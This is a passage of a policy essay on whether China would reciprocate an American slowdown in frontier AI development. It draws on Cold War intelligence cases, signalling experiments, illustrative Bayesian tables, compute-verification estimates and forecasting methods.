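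The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy thought the number was much lower, but their dissent was "sidelined", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

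Khrushchev's boasts are an exception to the rule that ambitious statements deserve more weight than reassuring ones. The Soviet Union was weaker than he wanted Washington to believe, and he hoped that looking strong would deter an attack. But the bluff also helped to justify a large American build-up. A Chinese official who exaggerated his country's progress in AI might be taking the same risk for the same reason.

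Within four years of Sputnik, the photographs showed that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but they could not show why. Khrushchev might have been content with a small force, or he might have been waiting for a better missile than his first one, which was large, slow to fuel and easy to attack. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

That build-up does not prove that he had always intended it, because by then the United States had deployed about 1,000 missiles, Moscow had been forced to back down over Cuba, and Khrushchev had lost power. An analyst who said in 1961 that the Soviets were not racing would have been right at the time but would have badly misjudged the rest of the decade.

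### Soviet biological weapons

Biological weapons come closest to a real test of how a rival responds to American restraint. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. From the mid-1970s it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

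A strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. His admission came 20 years after the treaty, and outsiders had underestimated the Soviet effort.

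The United States stopped its programme, while Moscow signed a treaty and then expanded its own. This is good evidence against relying on a promise that nobody can check, and it may be the best precedent for a hawk. It is weaker evidence that Moscow would have gone ahead whatever it believed about the United States, because some Soviet officials apparently thought the Americans had only hidden their programme. A country that races only when it thinks its rival is racing would also have continued if it held that belief.

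Nixon's decision also required little sacrifice, because the United States had nuclear weapons for retaliation and its generals hardly needed what it gave up. A suspicious Soviet official could therefore doubt that the decision meant much. Nobody knows whether requiring inspections would have made Moscow comply or refuse to sign.

The programme was also easy to hide. A plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines, so satellite photographs of the buildings could not reveal their purpose. A secret AGI project inside a Chinese company would be similarly hard to identify, and would most likely come to light the same way, through someone who had worked on it.

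### China's nuclear forces

The last case, which is still unresolved, concerns China itself. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its official texts have long said that it keeps only the minimum force its security requires. A 2019 defence white paper repeated this. For decades the arsenal fitted that description, and in 2020 the Pentagon estimated it at a little over 200 warheads.

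In 2011 a team at Georgetown University suggested that China might be hiding many more warheads in tunnels, as many as 3,000, but most specialists rejected that figure. In the summer of 2021 researchers unexpectedly found three fields of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts, in plain view on commercial satellite images. The fields had about 300 silos in all. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate had passed 600 warheads.

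Analysts who had expected China's nuclear force to stay small were wrong, though the official texts were not strictly false. How many missiles count as a "minimum" depends on how many an enemy could destroy or intercept. Chinese leaders could therefore build 300 silos without changing their stated policy, and other vague terms give them similar flexibility on AI.

One explanation for the build-up is that Beijing was reacting to American forces. In 2002 the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences, and it had also improved its conventional precision weapons. Chinese planners could have feared that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that defences would stop the rest. More silos would force an attacker to use more warheads, even if some were empty.

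On another view, Beijing wants a larger arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Others think Xi considers a large arsenal part of being a great power. According to an article republished by New Kontinent, China aspires to roughly match the American and Russian arsenals over the next decade or so. These motives can coexist, and photographs of silos are not evidence for one over another.

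Further growth in the arsenal would help to separate the two explanations. A government that only wanted to survive a first strike could stop once enough of its missiles were safe, while one that wanted parity would continue until it had thousands of warheads. But if the United States keeps expanding its defences, the number of missiles needed for survival will rise too, and analysts will again be unable to tell whether the growth is a response to those defences or part of a plan to reach parity.

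### What settled these cases

| Case | Direction of American error | What corrected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German atomic bomb** | Too high | Captured papers and scientists | About 5 years |
| **Soviet hydrogen bomb** | Some too high, some too low | Russian archives and participants | More than 40 years |
| **Missile gap** | Too high | Satellite photographs | About 4 years |
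| **Soviet biological weapons** | Too low | Defectors, then site visits | 17 to 20 years |
| **China's nuclear forces** | Too low | Satellite photographs | About a year for the silos; motives still disputed |

Public statements did not settle any of the five cases. Khrushchev's boasts worsened the error about missiles, and Soviet denials helped prolong the error about biological weapons. China's stated policy of keeping a minimum nuclear force was too vague to support any prediction. The most accurate public texts were the German physics journals, where physicists were writing for each other rather than for foreign governments.

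Analysts corrected their mistakes fastest when what they feared was large and visible. A missile silo has few other uses, so analysts can judge capability from a photograph almost at once. AI is more like the vaccine plants than the silos, because a data centre is just as visible as a silo but looking at it doesn't show what it is used for.

Motives took far longer to establish. Foreigners could study them properly only after the German and Soviet governments had collapsed, and some are still disputed. It will probably be decades before anyone can learn from the Chinese government's archives what Xi would do about AGI, and American policymakers cannot wait that long.

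Governments did not always change course, even when they got a prompt answer. The United States finished the atomic bomb after learning that Germany had none, and it kept building missiles after its satellites had disproved the supposed Soviet lead. By then each programme had other purposes, and many people depended on it.

The five cases are famous largely for mistakes or surprises, so readers can't use them to estimate how often governments misjudge their rivals. Suppose American officials made 200 such judgments during the Cold War and got 180 right. Historians would still write mostly about the other 20, and a reader who knew only the five best-known judgments might conclude that officials were nearly always wrong. Sherman Kent made a similar complaint when critics judged his office by its 1962 estimate on Cuba.

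The direction of the errors is also a poor guide. Two estimates were too high, two were too low, and one was wrong in both directions, but a different choice of cases could easily have produced a four-to-one split. The cases also exclude programmes that a rival successfully hid and then abandoned, because nobody outside ever learned of them.

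## What evidence would settle the question?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato would probably say that no evidence could settle the question. In a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he argues that great powers cannot be confident of one another's intentions. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for a major rival, and they can lie about them.

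Rosato also rejects most indirect clues. A state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals, so knowing its goals does not reveal its plans. Its past conduct is a good guide only while its leaders, their goals and their circumstances stay the same. Even someone who learned a government's current plans could not know what it would want after a change of leader or a new technology. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, makes the same case about supposedly friendly pairs of states, such as Britain and the United States around 1900.

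Other scholars, including Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, think governments can do better. Kydd's model implies that a well-meaning state can always find a cooperative step that is not too risky to take but that a hostile state would lose too much by copying. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. Pairs of players chose twice whether to cooperate. "Benign" players earned most if both cooperated, while "hostile" players earned most by betraying a partner who cooperated. Players knew the odds that their partner was benign, but not their partner's type.

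When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85%. Since about half of all players were benign, they were at most 1.5 times as likely as other players to make a cooperative move in the first case, and nearly 5.7 times as likely in the second.

That is a real gain in information, but distrust still prevented some cooperation. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at the moderate stakes that Kydd's theory favours. So Rosato seems right that confidence is hard to reach, but wrong if he means that evidence cannot usefully change an estimate.

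*Against Optimism*, a 2021 chapter, disputes the idea that many weak clues can add up to dependable evidence. That doubt is reasonable when the clues share a source, as Chinese official texts often do. Chip imports and a defector's testimony would be much closer to independent of each other.

Rosato's point about future intentions is harder to answer, because Xi may not have decided how he would respond to an American slowdown. Analysts could still estimate his likely choice from what his advisers believe about AGI and what they would gain or lose. But his choice would also depend on what Washington offered, so an American test of his intentions could partly create them.

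### Possible observations, ranked

The table lists evidence that would bear on the question, with the strongest at the top. Each number is an illustrative guess at how likely analysts would be to observe the evidence under that hypothesis, assuming they were in a position to do so. The ratio compares the probability under the unconditional racer hypothesis with the probability under the conditional racer hypothesis.

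| Observation | Unconditional racer | Conditional racer | Fast follower | Application-first | Ratio | How obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China could overtake a paused America but holds back | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1:20 | Only after a long US pause |
| Internal plan to speed ahead during a US pause | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12:1 | By a leak, or decades later |
| Beijing accepts intrusive mutual inspections | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1:10 | Only after a serious offer |
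| Senior insider says leaders would race regardless | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5:1 | By luck |
| National AGI programme with central control of computing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1:1 | Within months, if it is large |
| Beijing stops holding back American chips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1:1 | Within months |

The easiest observations to make are the least useful for the American debate. A reader who gave each hypothesis 25% and then learned of a national AGI programme should raise the combined probability of the two hypotheses in which China is racing from 50% to 84%, but still couldn't tell which of the two was true. A secret budget would have the same weakness, because it would show how much Beijing was spending on AGI but not whether it would stop if America did. A Chinese contingency plan for an American pause would be the most useful document, but there may not be one.

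If China had a chance to overtake and held back, the probability that it is an unconditional racer would fall from 25% to about 1%. This would not show that China wanted a deal, since a follower or an application-first developer would hold back too. Accepting inspections would be better evidence that it wanted one, and would raise the probability that China is a conditional racer from 25% to 48%.

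An insider's testimony is weaker evidence than a planning document because the insider might misunderstand the leadership, exaggerate to win asylum or be working for Beijing. Testimony would be much more convincing if two insiders who had never met gave the same account.

A refusal of inspections would be harder to interpret than an acceptance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

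Inspectors in a Chinese data centre might likewise learn how fast China could mobilise its computing power and which sites served the military. On the table's figures, an unconditional racer would be 1.9 times as likely as a conditional racer to refuse inspections (0.95/0.5). If the inspections were so intrusive that a conditional racer would accept them with a probability of only 0.1, the ratio would fall to about 1.06 (0.95/0.9), and a refusal would show almost nothing about which type China was. Washington would therefore learn more by asking only for the access that verification requires.

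### A limited American step

The most direct test is for the United States to slow down a little and see what China does. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind in 1962, *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side responds well, the first side takes bigger risks, and if not, it takes smaller ones.

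Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits Presidents John F. Kennedy and George H. W. Bush with using GRIT. In June 1963 Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the partial test ban followed within two months. But Khrushchev had already wanted some kind of test ban, so this success doesn't show that GRIT works on a rival who wants to race.

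American AI laboratories could stop all training runs above a stated size for 90 days and let outside observers confirm it. Washington would ask Beijing to do the same within 30 days. The American laboratories would keep their chips, staff and models, so they could resume at once. Some of their employees might welcome a pause. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry.

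Analysts should write down what each response would mean before the pause begins. These probabilities are again illustrative:

| China's response | Unconditional racer | Conditional racer | Fast follower | Application-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts more into frontier research | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Carries on as before | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Slows down but admits no observers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
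| Pauses and admits observers | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A reader who starts with 25% on each hypothesis would raise the unconditional racer to 75% if China sped up, or the conditional racer to 57% if China paused and admitted observers. But the most likely response, at 45%, is that China would carry on, which would lower the unconditional racer only to 22%. A conditional racer might easily carry on because it distrusted Washington, much as benign players in the laboratory did when trust was low. The reader could therefore learn very little from one step, which is a reason to plan several.

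The response most open to misreading is a Chinese slowdown without observers. It would raise the probability that China is a fast follower to 56% and lower the probability that it is a conditional racer to 22%. A follower like the one in Gan's model would slow down just because it had less to copy, but American diplomats might still announce that Beijing had tacitly agreed. Resuming American training would not expose the mistake, since a follower and a conditional racer would both speed up again. Analysts would have to check whether China had moved chips and researchers out of frontier work, or ask it to do something a follower would have no reason to do, such as admit observers.

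If China exploited the pause, the harm to America would depend on how far ahead it was. Suppose America leads by six months. If it stopped for 90 days while China kept improving at its old pace, China would close the gap by three months. If China sped up by half, it would close the gap by four and a half months, leaving America a month and a half ahead. If Washington noticed the acceleration after 30 days and ended the pause early, it would lose only about a month and a half of its lead.

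Analysts can also learn less from a short step. In Gan's analysis, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, so a 90-day pause would not give China a chance to overtake, and analysts could not make the observation at the top of the first table. Bidgood cites a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler: nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who reciprocates small steps will be trustworthy when the stakes are higher.

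Because China is a rising power, even a favorable response would be harder to interpret. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that a weaker state may cooperate because it has to, and stop once it grows stronger. China gives up less by pausing if it is short of chips than if it has plenty. It is also often unclear which issue a friendly act concerns. If Beijing agreed to pause during talks on tariffs, it might be trading the pause for lower tariffs and have no lasting interest in slower AI.

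One remedy is for the stronger side to maintain some pressure. According to *Hedging for Better Bets*, limited containment reduces what a rising state can gain by pretending to cooperate, which makes its cooperation more believable. That would be a reason to keep some chip controls during the pause. However, if China is racing mainly in response to containment, it might then refuse to reciprocate. Washington could pause large training runs at one time and relax a chip restriction at another. If it did both at once, it would not know which had produced the response.

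### What verification could reveal and miss

Observers would need to know where China's large computing sites are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of that size, so observers can usually find it in satellite images. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

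These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried to could perhaps hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Records of chip ownership help narrow the possibilities. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Others could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for worldwide.

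Whether a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a hidden site with 10,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it could carry out:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The hidden site could exceed the 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ limit during the pause, but not the 10²⁷ limit. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

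Finding a data centre is only half of the job, because observers also need to know what it is doing. Epoch AI acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips
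- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little preparation, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could be more precise, but a determined government could probably get around them until engineers have developed them much further. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, checking compliance with AI rules in data centres could be possible within a few years. A first American step would therefore have to rely mostly on people, satellites and a limit high enough that small hidden sites would not matter.

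Verification would also miss progress that takes little computing power. Daley notes that better algorithms could let a permitted training run produce a model as capable as one from a forbidden run, and that developers can improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers. Even perfect inspections would show what Chinese laboratories were doing but not why. If China kept to a verified pause, it might want mutual restraint, or it might have had no large training runs planned.

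### Tests that both sides accept in advance

A clear Chinese response might not end the argument in Washington. *Price of Peace* reports two survey experiments on how Americans saw the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal drove opinions further apart. A Chinese pause could divide hawks and doves in the same way, with each side interpreting it after the fact.

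Scholars who disputed *What Does China Want?*, including Gruffydd-Jones, criticised its method only after publication. They would have less room to do so if both sides had chosen the test together. Psychologists call this an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents first agree on a method and on which results would count against each of them.

Analysts with opposing views are easy to find. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China is competing to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses as widely as possible. The Jamestown Foundation thinks AGI is central to Beijing's strategy. Analysts from each camp could give probabilities for a question with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether Beijing will put most of China's advanced AI chips under one organisation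 by the end of 2028.

Suppose the hawk says 30% and the dove says 5%. If it happened, the hawk's view would gain by a factor of 6. If it did not, the dove's would gain by 0.95/0.7, or only about 1.36. A common way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, where lower is better:

score = (probability given − outcome)², with the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

If Beijing did not pool the chips, the hawk would score 0.09 and the dove 0.0025. One question proves little, since an event that a sensible forecaster gives a 30% chance will usually not happen. A consistent difference in scores over 50 varied questions would be hard to dismiss.

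Forecasters have shown that predictions about contested subjects can be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 people who made predictions in 2022 about AI, nuclear war and other dangers. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, specialists did about as well as "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. That is a reason to include both groups in forecasts about China and AI, and to be wary of claims that expertise on either subject is enough.

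Existing forecasts and surveys provide little evidence about whether China would reciprocate. The Metaculus forecasting question *US-China AI Treaty?* drew only 11 people, who gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale and 5% if it did not. The ban or sale happened without a treaty, but that outcome is consistent with either figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) came closer by asking professional forecasters how likely various US-China confidence-building measures were to succeed, but those measures concerned AI and nuclear weapons, not the pace of frontier research.

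In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. These students do not make policy, and the survey did not ask them to suppose that America had already paused, which might have raised or lowered support. MIRI, a research institute that worries about losing control of AI, collects encouraging statements by Xi and other leaders in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But statements of willingness are easy to make, and forecasters could learn more by predicting whether Beijing will accept a specific offer.

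### Enough evidence to act on

American officials do not need to settle what China wants before choosing a policy. They need to know whether the chance of reciprocation is high enough to justify the risk. In the simplest case, a step is worth taking if:

chance of reciprocation > cost if exploited ÷ (cost if exploited + benefit if reciprocated)

Suppose the United States would gain 10 units from a verified Chinese pause and lose 4 if China exploited the step. The step is then worth taking if the chance that China reciprocates is above 4/14, or 29%. Using the earlier illustrative figures, a reader who considered the four hypotheses equally likely would put the chance of a pause with observers at about 18%, which is too low. If faster detection cut the loss from exploitation to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 9% and the same reader should favour the step, even without new evidence about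 Xi's intentions.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every other response as exploitation, when China might just carry on. It also leaves out the value of what Washington would learn. That value is zero for an official who would keep racing whatever China did, so it would help to ask officials beforehand which responses would change their minds.

Beliefs about AI can matter more than beliefs about China. If being first to AGI brought permanent dominance, being exploited might mean a loss of 100 units, and the threshold would rise to 91%. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in exercises about a sudden AGI crisis, held at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought was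 left. Two officials could therefore agree on how likely China is to reciprocate and still disagree about whether to slow down.
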